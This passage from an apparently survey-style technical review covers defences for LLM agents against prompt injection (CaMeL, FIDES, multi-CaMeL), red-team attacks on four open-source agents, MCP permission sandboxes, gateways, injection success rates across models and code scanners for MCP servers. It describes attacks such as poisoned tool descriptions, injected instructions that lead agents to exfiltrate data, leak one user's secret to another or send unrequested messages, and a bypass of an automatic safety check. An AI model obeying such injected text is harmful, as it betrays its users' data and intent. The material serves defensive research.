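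1. The planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program gets the forecast, stores it in a variable and emails the contents of the variable to Ana.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. If the forecast needs summarising, the interpreter gives it to the second, quarantined model and stores the answer in another variable.
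4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy uses the tags to allow or deny the call.

The attacker's sentence now ends up in a variable that the planning model never reads. The program has no step that opens the bank's message, so the sentence cannot trigger one, even if it completely fools the quarantined model. Ana might still receive a false forecast, because the attacker controls the variable's contents.

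*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this guarantee control-flow integrity. The agent can take only the paths in a plan that depends on the user's instruction and other trusted information. That trusted information includes the tool descriptions, so a poisoned description, such as the search tool's hidden instruction to include an API key, would go straight to the planning model. CaMeL therefore protects against what a tool returns, but someone still has to vouch for its description.

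Untrusted data can also affect which of the planned paths the agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner must prepare for screens it has not seen, so an average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. One attack in the paper disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The plan included a branch for dismissing such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site without leaving the plan. A policy is little help here because a click at certain coordinates has no fixed meaning, unlike a request to send an email.

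The restriction also makes agents less useful. Foerster and colleagues' system kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 industrial tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Developers also had to document the exact format of every tool's output, because the planning model writes code to process results it never receives.

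According to *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Python features such as dynamic typing and exceptions make it hard to prove in advance how information will flow through a plan. *CaMeLoT* addresses this by adding temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, so that software can verify a plan before it runs.

### Tracking where data came from

FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model choose one action at a time, as in an ordinary agent. It gives each piece of data an integrity label, which marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it.

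When FIDES combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people allowed to read both pieces may read it. If Ana, Ben and Carl may read one document and Ben, Carl and Dee may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a text based on both. FIDES does not track which passages in the context influenced the model's output, so it gives the output the combined label of everything in the context.

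Before each tool call, ordinary code can apply two rules. An action with real consequences must come from a trusted context, and data may go only to people on its list of readers. In the weather example, the first rule would stop the agent from forwarding the bank's message. But it would also stop the email to Ana, because the forecast has made the whole context untrusted.

FIDES avoids this by putting the forecast in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The agent can then send the forecast to Ana without the model reading it. The policy can require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted message body. If Ana is not permitted to read the bank's message, the second rule stops the agent from sending it to her.

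Sometimes the model's next step depends on what a variable contains, for example whether an email contains a meeting request. FIDES can restrict a quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer. An attacker may still cause the wrong answer, but a single bit can't carry a new instruction.

The formal guarantee for confidential data is called explicit secrecy. It requires that when the same sequence of operations runs on two sets of stored data that differ only in their secrets, everything an outsider can see is the same in both cases. The guarantee does not cover the choice of operations, so someone who can observe which tools the agent calls may still infer something about the secrets.

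With its policy checks on, FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo tests. With the checks off, 21 attacks succeeded. Costa and colleagues also measured how many tasks GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed when there was no attack:

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
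| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Security reduced the average completion rate across the four environments from 84% to 50%. Part of this loss occurred because the model sometimes confused variable names. Using o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised completion in the travel environment from 41% to 68%.

Better models will not remove the rest of the loss. In about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks, the right action depends on the content of the data. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks the resulting payment because the file is untrusted.

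The security result also relied on favourable labelling. The researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. Nobody has an equivalent list of attacks for real tools, and wrongly marking data as trusted would let an attack through.

### Separate contexts for each tool

Operating systems isolate each program's memory, and Pirch and colleagues suggest doing the same with the text a model reads. Each tool call would get its own context with only the data it needs, and results would pass through explicit channels. None of the four agents they studied did this deliberately.

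Text is harder to contain than code because when one agent passes its results to another, the second agent may follow them as instructions. An ordinary program's code stays the same when it receives another program's output.

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinator had to get information about job applicants from a database agent and have a notification agent send a summary to Julie on Slack. The researchers hid an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator and database agent kept to their plans. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the notification agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added the email to its plan.

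They also proved that the problem is general. In any system with more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will lead an agent to fetch that data and include it in another agent's instructions. The proof assumes only that agents can pass on a tool's result, which most useful systems require.

The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request that one agent sends to another into a message and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, so that data can travel only in the variables, which the receiving planner doesn't read. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attack attempts per model, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that got past the individual CaMeL agents had crossed from one agent to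 another. On the industrial tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered completion by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this benchmark even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence of general resistance, because attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every frontier model in large-scale tests. CaMeL's main advantage is that its guarantee doesn't depend on how persuasive the attacker's text is.

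### Whether agents need a new security theory

Li and colleagues argue that the well-known attacks on agents need no new theory, because each exploits the lack of a protection that operating systems already have. Pirch and colleagues hold a similar view, but consider some agent abilities insecure by design. The designs above largely support this view. CaMeL and FIDES apply older ideas about capabilities and information flow, and Android researchers had already used the same kind of guarantee as FIDES to track private data in apps.

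Chu (2026) takes the opposite view in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, a review of 116 papers, arguing that these threats have no direct counterpart in traditional software security and need a new framework. One reason is that actions that are each authorised can combine to cause harm. This is less new than it sounds, because the Tymshare compiler also did only what it had permission to do.

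Chu also offers a theorem that a control in one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another layer, which is a good argument against relying on a sandbox alone. Still, FIDES can block an email based on text that entered through a different tool, because the label travels with the data from one layer to the next.

The stronger argument is that text an attacker plants in an agent's long-term memory can take effect weeks later in an unrelated session. Labels would help only if they stayed attached to the stored text for that long. Chu found no benchmark that tests such delayed attacks, so the AgentDojo results don't show whether FIDES or CaMeL would stop them.

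Li and colleagues list five problems for which no operating-system defence transfers directly. For example, an agent writes its own audit log, and it receives error messages as text that can change what it does next. They propose restoring the missing property first, for instance with a log that the agent cannot edit, which is more an engineering task than a theoretical one.

Existing theory helps least when the user wants the agent to follow someone else's text, as with the bill. An access check can establish that the agent may make payments, and a label can record that the bill came from outside, but neither can determine whether the user intended this payment. FIDES blocks such actions, and CaMeL allows only those that its planner planned in advance. A new theory would have to define how much authority a stranger's text should have over a particular task.

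## Attack experiments on agents with isolated tools

The Nooks researchers tested their isolation with random errors, but agents also need to be tested with deliberate attacks. Pirch and colleagues attacked four agents, three of which ran with a sandbox. The sandboxes stopped most attacks on the host machine, but none of the agents kept one user's data away from another user.

### Sixteen attacks on four agents

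The researchers divided open-source agents into four types and chose the most popular of each type on GitHub in May 2026. OpenClaw is a general assistant that can use its owner's files, email, calendar and command line. IronClaw is a security-focused rewrite of OpenClaw that runs its tools in a sandbox, except those it calls through an MCP server. Nanobot keeps its central loop under 6,000 lines so that people can review it. NemoClaw, from Nvidia, filters network traffic and runs OpenClaw inside a container, which limits what a program can see of the machine.

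OpenClaw does not use a sandbox by default. Neither does Nanobot, but the researchers switched its sandbox on because the project recommends it.

In 11 of the 16 scenarios, the attacker was someone who could send the agent messages, such as a second user of a shared assistant. In the other five, the attack came through a skill. The attacker knew the agent's source code and default settings but had no direct access to the machine.

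A model's output can describe actions that never happened, so the researchers monitored the agent and every process or container it started with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel. An attempt succeeded if the monitor detected the target event, such as a write to a protected file, within a time limit. Before each test, the researchers restored the agent's virtual machine to a clean copy so that one attack could not affect the next. They tried each attack up to three times and counted it as successful if any attempt worked.

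The table shows how many attacks succeeded, out of those that applied to each agent.

| Target | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands and downloaded code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Data of other users and skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Host files, settings and credentials | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Outgoing messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
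| Logs and audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

Sandboxing made the clearest difference in attacks on host files, settings and credentials. All five of these attacks worked on OpenClaw, but only 2 of 15 worked on the three sandboxed agents. Both exceptions came from small mistakes, which let an attacker change IronClaw's configuration and read NemoClaw's system prompt, the standing instructions that the runtime gives the model.

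Four attacks did not apply to IronClaw, partly because it has fewer features, so its total of seven makes it look more secure than it is. More than half of the attacks that did apply succeeded.

NemoClaw has the most complete sandbox of the four, yet all five attacks on other users' and skills' data succeeded against it. Its container surrounds the whole agent, which protects the host from the agent, but nothing inside the container separates the users, skills and stored memories from one another.

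Two attacks worked on every agent. In one, the agent gave one user's secret to another. In the other, it sent an unrequested message to a third person. A sandbox cannot stop either, because the agent needs access to its users' conversations and to a messaging account. The designers expected the agents only to reply to people who had written to them, but no code enforced this.

Some protections did little in practice. For example, OpenClaw's security audit searched skills for only one way of writing a dangerous function call and missed other valid ways.

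The researchers mostly used default settings, and a careful owner could choose stricter ones. They ran the main tests with only one model, Qwen3.5-122B. They also tried only direct attacks, so an agent that resisted all of them could still be vulnerable to an attack with more steps. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts, which is reasonable because a real attacker can also try again, but it does not show how reliably each attack works. The researchers reported the flaws to the developers, so later versions may be more secure.

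### Android-style permissions for MCP servers

A sandbox needs a list of what each tool may use. On Android, an app declares the permissions it needs and the user grants or refuses them. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) adapted this model to MCP servers. Each server gets a manifest, a file that lists general capabilities such as reading files or connecting to the network. When the server starts, the user narrows each capability to particular folders, web addresses or environment variables (named settings that often hold API keys).

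AgentBound then enforces the permissions as follows:

1. It starts the server in a Docker container that has no privileges by default.
2. It makes only the approved folders and environment variables available in the container. A folder can be read-only.
3. It installs the server's software while the network is still open.
4. It looks up the numerical addresses of the approved websites, adds them to the container's firewall and blocks all other traffic.

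If the agent asks for a permission that the manifest does not cover, AgentBound stops the launch. Like Nooks, it works with existing code, so tool authors do not have to rewrite anything.

The third step leaves a gap, because the network limits do not yet apply to code that runs during installation. The prototype also does not enforce permissions for devices such as cameras and, like any sandbox on the user's machine, cannot contain remote servers.

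Few server authors are likely to write manifests by hand, so the researchers used language models to generate them from source code. A small model wrote five drafts for each server, and a larger one checked them against the code and merged them. The researchers did this for 296 of the 300 most popular servers in one directory. According to the manifests, 83% of the servers needed outgoing network access, 80% read environment variables, 74% read files and 49% wrote them. Most of these servers therefore need some of the access an attacker would want.

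The reported figure of 80.9% correct for the generated manifests rests on few replies. The researchers sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, and 74% did not respond. The paper's percentages imply that developers accepted 17 manifests, rejected 4 and were still discussing 4. The 80.9% is the share accepted among the 21 with a decision. Developers who replied may also differ from those who did not.

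As a second check, two of the researchers wrote manifests for 48 servers. The generated manifests agreed with theirs on 96.5% of individual capabilities, partly because most servers clearly don't need most capabilities, such as microphone access. Only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the generated manifest left out a capability that the researchers had included. This is the safer kind of mistake because AgentBound blocks whatever is not on the list, so a feature may not work but the server gets no extra access.

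### What AgentBound blocked and missed

The researchers first wrote a server that tried to steal the user's private SSH key, which gives access to other computers. Without AgentBound it succeeded. With only the network blocked, it read the key but could not send it anywhere. With file access restricted as well, it could not read the key.

The next experiment tested AgentBound on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It stopped all the attacks in eight of them and some in a ninth. Two of the eight looked like ordinary map and weather services but secretly switched to an attacker's address, which the firewall blocked.

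The other five attacks used only permitted actions. In the wallet attack, a second server's description tells the model to redirect transfers. The wallet still contacts its usual service, so the container doesn't block them. Another server had a flaw that let an attacker tamper with database queries, and AgentBound had to allow that server to use the database. Nooks had a similar limit with drivers that returned wrong data.

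The tests also relied on sensible permissions. The researchers wrote or checked the manifests, and one researcher approved the specific folders and addresses, but an ordinary user might approve more of them.

The container's overhead was low enough to be practical, at most about 0.4 seconds when a server started and less than a millisecond for each operation afterwards.

### Gateways that check each call

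A container limits what a tool's process can reach. A gateway sits between the agent and its tools or the network and can block individual requests. NemoClaw has a gateway for network traffic, and it was the only one of the four agents to block a request for an arbitrary web page. It still sent the unwanted message, because the agent needed access to its chat service. To prevent that, a gateway would have to check a message's recipient as well as the service that carries it.

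*Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) puts the gateway in the kernel. Son argues that many existing safety checks are libraries that run in the same process as the agent, so the agent's code can skip or overwrite them. In Anima OS, an operating system Son wrote for this purpose, agents run in a WebAssembly sandbox and can reach tools only through functions that the kernel provides.

The gateway first checks that the call is well formed, that the agent is trusted enough to use the tool and has not made too many calls, and that the arguments contain no known attack phrases. A small language model then classifies the call as dangerous or safe. The gateway blocks the call if the model's confidence that it is dangerous exceeds 90%, and allows it with a warning if that confidence is between 70% and 90%. Finally, the gateway applies 12 fixed rules. If the model is unavailable, the gateway blocks every call.

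Son tested the gateway on 101 tool calls, 37 of them dangerous. It blocked 30 of the dangerous calls, along with 9 of the 64 harmless ones. Without the language model, it caught only 10 dangerous calls. One it missed was a command to rename files on a web server, which looked routine but would have hidden the whole site.

These results suggest that fixed rules are not enough to judge what a call means. But the layer the defense relies on most, a language model with seven billion parameters, is also the hardest to verify. Nobody can test it as completely as Anderson required of a reference monitor, and the kernel adds about 194,000 lines of code to verify.

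Son also found that six of the 59 routes from agents and programs to the system reached resources without a gateway check, including the routes for sending and receiving messages. This finding replaced an earlier claim that the gateway covered every route. The gateway does not yet inspect what tools return, so injected text still reaches the model. Son worked alone and labelled the test calls, so others need to confirm the detection rate.

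| Control | What it can refuse | What still got through in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Container with permissions (AgentBound) | Files, environment variables and network addresses that the user did not approve | Misuse of an approved service, such as a transfer to the wrong wallet |
| Network gateway (NemoClaw) | Web requests to unapproved addresses | An unwanted message over the approved chat service |
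| Kernel gateway (Governed MCP) | Tool calls that break a rule or that a model judges dangerous | 7 of 37 dangerous calls |

The model check took about 0.36 seconds per call, and the other checks together took about 11 microseconds. One gateway can therefore handle roughly three calls a second, which is enough for one agent but would slow down many agents sharing it.

### Permission prompts and the people who answer them

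AgentBound and many agents leave the final decision to the user. Song and colleagues tested how well this works in a study of 20 people, most of them students, researchers and developers who already knew something about MCP. The participants chose servers for a travel-planning agent from a mock marketplace of 13, four of them malicious. Fifteen chose at least one malicious server. The researchers then revealed that four were malicious and asked the participants to find them. Eight found none, and only one found all four.

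In interviews, nine of the 20 participants said that after the first few uses they no longer examined warnings and permission requests closely. Five habitually switched on automatic approval. The only participant who had found every malicious server, a developer with a security background and more than five years' experience, said that after checking a couple of times they would "find it troublesome and just approve everything by default". Training users to recognise attacks would not have solved this problem, because the developer could already recognise them.

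The sample was small, and the researchers recruited partly through participants' own contacts, so the exact proportions may not apply to other users. The explanation is still plausible. A phone app asks for a few permissions, but an agent may call dozens of tools within minutes. If nearly every request is harmless, reading each one carefully rarely seems worth the effort.

Broad permissions reduce the number of prompts but give each tool more access than it needs. One developer who reviewed an AgentBound manifest said that permission to read environment variables should name the exact variables. Otherwise, a server that needs one API key could read every variable. Another pointed out that the manifest included file access the server never used. AgentBound lets server authors list fixed needs in advance, such as the one web address a weather server contacts, so that users do not have to specify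 them each time. It still asks users about needs that change between tasks, such as folders.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an Auto Mode that replaces permission prompts with an automatic safety check. It became the default in mid-August (Heaton, 2026, *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*). An outside firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed, specifically for the agent, an attack that worked in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts.

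Rehberger's attack used a website that made the agent's normal way of reading a page fail. The agent's attempts to solve the problem led it to run the attacker's code. The attack contained no harmful instruction that the check could have recognised. The two results are compatible because the firm measured resistance to its own scenarios, while Rehberger looked for something they had missed.

### Injection rates for current models

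Models have become much harder to fool during 2026, although the results depend heavily on the setting. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

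If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance of success, the attackers' cumulative success rate would have exceeded 78.6% within ten attempts. The actual increase was slower, which suggests that almost all attacks failed in some scenarios while attacks in others succeeded easily. An average rate can therefore hide tasks in which an agent is quite vulnerable.

Later models did better. VentureBeat reported in May that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against its successor, Opus 5, in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September,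 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it covers.

In some of these tests, attackers adapt their methods to the model. Digital Applied (2026) reports that in Anthropic's June tests, with 200 attempts per scenario, adaptive attacks on coding succeeded 0.41% of the time against Anthropic's newest models, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8.

OpenAI's figures show that attacks through tools remain harder to stop than direct ones. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive in outside content such as web pages. That means about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded, compared with one direct attack in 10,000.

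Companies choose different tests, so their figures are hard to compare. *FrontierBreach*, by the security firm PromptArmor, tests models from many companies on the same long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The attacks are based on methods PromptArmor has seen in practice, and the firm ran each test five times on each model.

| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error (95%) |
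|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

The margins overlap for several of the leading models, so their order is uncertain, but the gap between them and the weakest models is much larger than the margins. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, which gives it a reason to emphasise the danger, but its benchmark also shows rapid progress. OpenAI's rate fell from 33.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

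### Whether better models close the gap

Pirch and colleagues repeated their attacks on OpenClaw and IronClaw with other models to see how much the model mattered. With GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, the number of successful attacks fell from 16 to 5 on OpenClaw but only from 7 to 6 on IronClaw.

One likely reason the better model helped less on IronClaw is that the sandbox already stopped many of the same attacks. GPT-5.5 prevented all five attacks on OpenClaw's host files, settings and credentials, but IronClaw's sandbox had already stopped four of those five. The one additional attack GPT-5.5 stopped on IronClaw was the theft of another user's secret, and it still retrieved the secret and only hid part of it in the reply.

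Five attacks that failed against GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw succeeded against it in IronClaw, including the unwanted message and the change to the agent's configuration. The researchers suggest that the identity a runtime gives its model encourages it to be helpful and to assume that its surroundings are safe. To save money, they did not adapt their OpenClaw attacks to the new model, so five probably underestimates what an attacker could achieve.

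Newer models resist injection better than GPT-5.5, so the same experiment might now produce fewer successful attacks. But even a 2% success rate is a serious risk when an attacker can easily place the same text where thousands of agents will read it. An agent that handles private data needs both better training, which makes each attack less likely to work, and a sandbox, which limits the damage from attacks that do.

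Some of the remaining failures can happen without anyone fooling the model, because several users with legitimate requests share an assistant and the model has to infer which stored information belongs to whom. Pirch and colleagues propose that the runtime keep a separate history and workspace for each user, so that one person's request never brings another's data into the context. Operating systems have long separated users this way, and the separation would work equally well with a model that is easy to fool.

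## Static verification of drivers and scanning of agent tools

Sandboxes and gateways limit the damage a tool can do while it runs. Driver vendors also use static analysis to look for faults in a driver's code without running it. Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier (SDV) could prove that a driver never broke certain rules. Scanners for agent tools use related methods and find many ordinary bugs, but no comparable rule defines when a tool's description misleads a model.

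### Rules for using the kernel

Windows drivers call a large number of kernel functions, many of which have rules about when a driver may call them. A driver that breaks a rule rarely crashes the machine at once, so the mistake is hard to trace. *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2006) describes how Static Driver Verifier (SDV) finds such mistakes in a driver's source code.

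SDV came with over 60 rules. Each is a small state machine that records what the driver has done and defines which calls would now be errors. One rule requires a driver to alternate between acquiring and releasing a lock. Another forbids a driver from reporting the same request as complete twice, because the kernel may already have reused the request's memory. The rules took more than three years to develop, partly because kernel experts often disagreed about subtle points.

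SDV analyses a driver without the source code of Windows, so Microsoft wrote a simplified, deliberately hostile model of the operating system for it. In the model, a kernel function that almost always succeeds in practice can also fail, and SDV considers both outcomes at every call. The model also calls the driver's own functions with arbitrary inputs and, for some rules, from arbitrary starting states.

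This approach found an error in the Windows parallel port driver that code reviews and extensive testing had missed. The driver could complete the same request twice if Windows was closing the port just as the user removed it, for example by taking a laptop out of its docking station. To trigger the error, a tester would have had to get the timing of these two events exactly right.

### Checking a lock with SLAM

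SDV's analysis engine, SLAM, exploits the fact that most of a driver's code is irrelevant to any one rule. To check a lock in a driver of 100,000 lines, SLAM may need to track only whether the lock is held at each line. That gives about 200,000 states, few enough to examine all of them.

Ball and colleagues give an example of a driver that processes requests in a loop. In simplified form, it looks like this:

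```
repeat
    take the lock
    old = count
    if a request is waiting
        release the lock
        process the request
        count = count + 1
until count equals old
release the lock
```

SLAM checks it as follows:

1. **Add the rule.** SLAM inserts a check after every call that takes or releases the lock. Taking a lock that is already held, or releasing one that is not, leads to an error. The question is now whether the program can ever reach that error.
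2. **Simplify.** SLAM keeps one true-or-false variable, "the lock is held", and discards everything else. It no longer knows when a request is waiting or when the loop ends, so it allows both possibilities each time.
3. **Search.** SLAM explores every path through the simplified program and finds a violation. The driver takes the lock, finds no request, goes round the loop again and takes the lock a second time.
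4. **Test the violation.** SLAM follows the same path through the original code. If no request was waiting, `count` has not changed and still equals `old`, so the loop would have ended. The violation is impossible.
5. **Refine.** SLAM adds a second variable, "`count` differs from `old`", and lets the loop repeat only when it is true.
6. **Search again.** The lock is now held at the end of the loop only when the loop is about to stop. No path leads to the error, so the driver passes.

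If the path in step 4 had been possible, SDV would have shown it to the developer line by line. No method can decide for every program whether a path is possible, so SDV also reports paths for which SLAM cannot determine this. For the same reason, the cycle may never end, so SDV sets a time limit.

### Defects, false alarms and time-outs

Ball and colleagues ran SDV on 126 drivers that had been in use for years and that Windows kernel experts had reviewed. SDV reported 206 defects. The researchers investigated 65 of them with the drivers' developers and found that 53 were real and 12 (18%) were false alarms. Nearly all the false alarms came from mistakes in the rules or in the model of Windows.

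They give more detail for 26 sample drivers, each checked against 64 rules, for a total of 1,664 checks.

| Outcome | Checks |
|---|---|
| Passed immediately, because the driver had no route to the error | 885 |
| Passed after analysis | 661 |
| Error found | 32 |
| Timed out after 2,000 seconds | 64 |
| Analysis failed | 26 |

The published counts add up to 1,668, so at least one is slightly wrong, but about 93% of the checks passed. A check that times out doesn't show whether the driver breaks the rule.

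*SLAM2*, by Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, describes the second version of the engine. This version simplifies several statements together instead of one at a time, which preserves more information. It also tests a suspected violation both forwards from the start and backwards from the error, so it can find more of the contradictions that rule out a false path. The paper compares the two versions on 5,727 checks of 69 drivers, using the same rules.

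| Result | SLAM | SLAM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defects reported | 564 | 512 |
| False alarms among them | 51 | 2 |
| Checks without a useful result | 123 | 187 |

SLAM2 failed to reach a result more often than SLAM, partly because SLAM had passed some drivers too easily. In 64 cases, SLAM reported a pass where SLAM2 ran out of time or memory. The researchers had strong evidence that these passes came from faulty reasoning in SLAM, although they did not investigate each one.

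The paper's headline result, a fall in false alarms from 25.7% to under 4%, is harder to interpret. It appears to add the share of reported defects that were false to the share of all checks that gave no useful result, and the 25.7% came from older rules. The 2 false alarms in 512 reports are a better guide to how far a developer could trust a warning. Some of the test drivers contained deliberately inserted errors, so the number of defects does not measure how common bugs were in ordinary drivers.

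SLAM2 also missed two real defects found by another engine, Yogi, although SLAM2 found 18 that Yogi missed. Microsoft considered the results good enough to require its own Windows 7 drivers to pass SDV before release.

### What a passing driver can still get wrong

Neither SDV nor Nooks checks whether a driver operates its device correctly. Nooks protects against bad pointers, but SDV assumes that the driver has none. SDV also follows only one thread at a time, so it misses errors that occur when two threads interfere with each other. It can't prove that a driver will ever finish a request, so a driver that waits forever for a broken device could pass. Some bugs therefore reach users even when developers use static analysis.

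Microsoft has since retired SDV. In its *SDV Deprecation Announcement*, Microsoft said it would concentrate on CodeQL, which treats code as a database that developers can search for particular patterns. CodeQL works on more kinds of driver project and makes new checks simpler to write. But it cannot read SDV's rules directly, and Microsoft acknowledged that it did not yet offer equivalent checks.

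Microsoft's current certification process separates reliable checks from less reliable ones. According to Microsoft's *Run CodeQL Analysis on Windows Driver Code*, a driver that fails a "must-fix" check cannot be certified. Developers also have to run a larger set of "must-run" checks, but failing one doesn't block certification because some of these checks produce false positives.

### The eBPF verifier

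Linux is stricter with eBPF programs, which users load into the kernel for tasks such as filtering network traffic. Before the kernel runs one, a verifier follows the possible paths through its code and tracks the type and possible range of the value in each register. It rejects programs that might read memory they aren't allowed to use or might never finish.

The verifier rejects a program that reads the tenth byte of each network packet without first checking that the packet is at least ten bytes long. It rejects the program even if every packet on that network is longer, because nothing in the code guarantees this.

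The main difference from SDV is that the kernel refuses to load an eBPF program unless the verifier can show it is safe, whereas a driver could still run after its SDV check timed out. The verifier therefore rejects some harmless programs, which developers then have to rewrite. This strict rule is practical because eBPF programs are small and can call only approved kernel functions. The verifier also runs on the machine that will use the program, so it checks the code that the kernel is about to load.

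A program that passes the verifier can still block the wrong packets, and the verifier can have bugs. In 2020, an error in how it tracked the range of 32-bit values let an ordinary user take control of the kernel.

MCP servers are usually written in general-purpose languages such as Python or TypeScript and can call any library, so a check this strict would reject nearly all of them. Scanners for MCP servers instead look for known types of flaws, as CodeQL does for drivers.

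### Injection flaws in MCP servers

The most useful method is taint analysis, which traces data from a source an attacker can influence, such as a tool's argument, to a dangerous operation, such as running a command. If nothing checks the data along the way, there may be a flaw. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found such a flaw in Bytebot, an agent that operates a computer. Bytebot's file-writing tool inserted the file path into a command that ran with full privileges. A semicolon in the path could end that command and start another chosen by the attacker.

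General-purpose analysers often miss such flaws because they do not detect where outside data enters. According to *Unsafe by Flow* (2026), they can identify the standard ways web applications register their pages, but MCP servers register tools in many different ways.

*MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) surveys the available scanners and the threats to MCP servers. It argues that the attack surface has expanded from code to the natural-language descriptions that a model interprets. It reports no sample size, detection rate or error rate, so it offers no evidence of how well scanning works. Another group later tested the scanner it presents, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, with mixed results.

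Sun and colleagues report such figures for their own system, VIPER-MCP. The system first uses CodeQL to find a path from a tool's argument to a dangerous operation. A language model then writes a request intended to make an agent send harmful data along that path. VIPER-MCP runs the request, checks how far the data gets and revises the request. It reports a flaw only if the attack has a visible effect.

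The agent sometimes hindered attacks. In one server, the attack required a file path with a quotation mark in a particular place. The agent kept correcting the odd-looking path, so VIPER-MCP needed eight rounds to find a request that worked. These corrections are a weak defence because an attacker can also keep trying.

VIPER-MCP found 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 39,884 code repositories and confirmed each with a working attack. The researchers also compared it with two other scanners on 130 vulnerable servers and 130 that two security experts had judged free of such flaws.

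| Scanner | How it works | Vulnerable servers found | Safe servers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | Analyses code, then attacks | 120 of 130 | 0 of 130 |
| MCPSafetyScanner | Probes the running server | 47 of 130 | 56 of 130 |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | Judges descriptions and settings | 35 of 130 | 32 of 130 |

The comparison favours VIPER-MCP because 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers were ones it had already discovered. It missed ten servers, whose flaws were of types it does not look for, such as SQL injection. If all ten were among the other 63, it missed 16% of those, compared with the reported 7.7% of all 130, but that is still far lower than the miss rates of the other two. Cisco's scanner did worst at finding flaws because it assessed the tools' descriptions, while the flaws were in the code.

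### Flaws that involve several tools

VIPER-MCP examines one tool at a time, so it would miss an attack in which one tool writes a script and another runs it. Zha and colleagues built SCAN-MCP to find such chains of tools within a server. It uses a language model to summarise what each tool reads and can affect, and then to judge, for every pair of tools, whether the first could supply something the second uses, such as a file. Ordinary code links the matching pairs into chains of up to four tools and keeps those that lead from untrusted input to a dangerous operation. Finally, the model describes an attack and its expected effect.

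The researchers ran SCAN-MCP on 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, collected between April and July 2025. It produced 27,123 reports, 31% of them about chains. To see how many reports were correct, the researchers randomly selected 100 servers, matching the collection's mix of marketplaces and programming languages. An analyst tried each reported attack in an isolated virtual machine and counted it as confirmed only if the predicted effect occurred.

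| Scanner | Reports on the 100 servers | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
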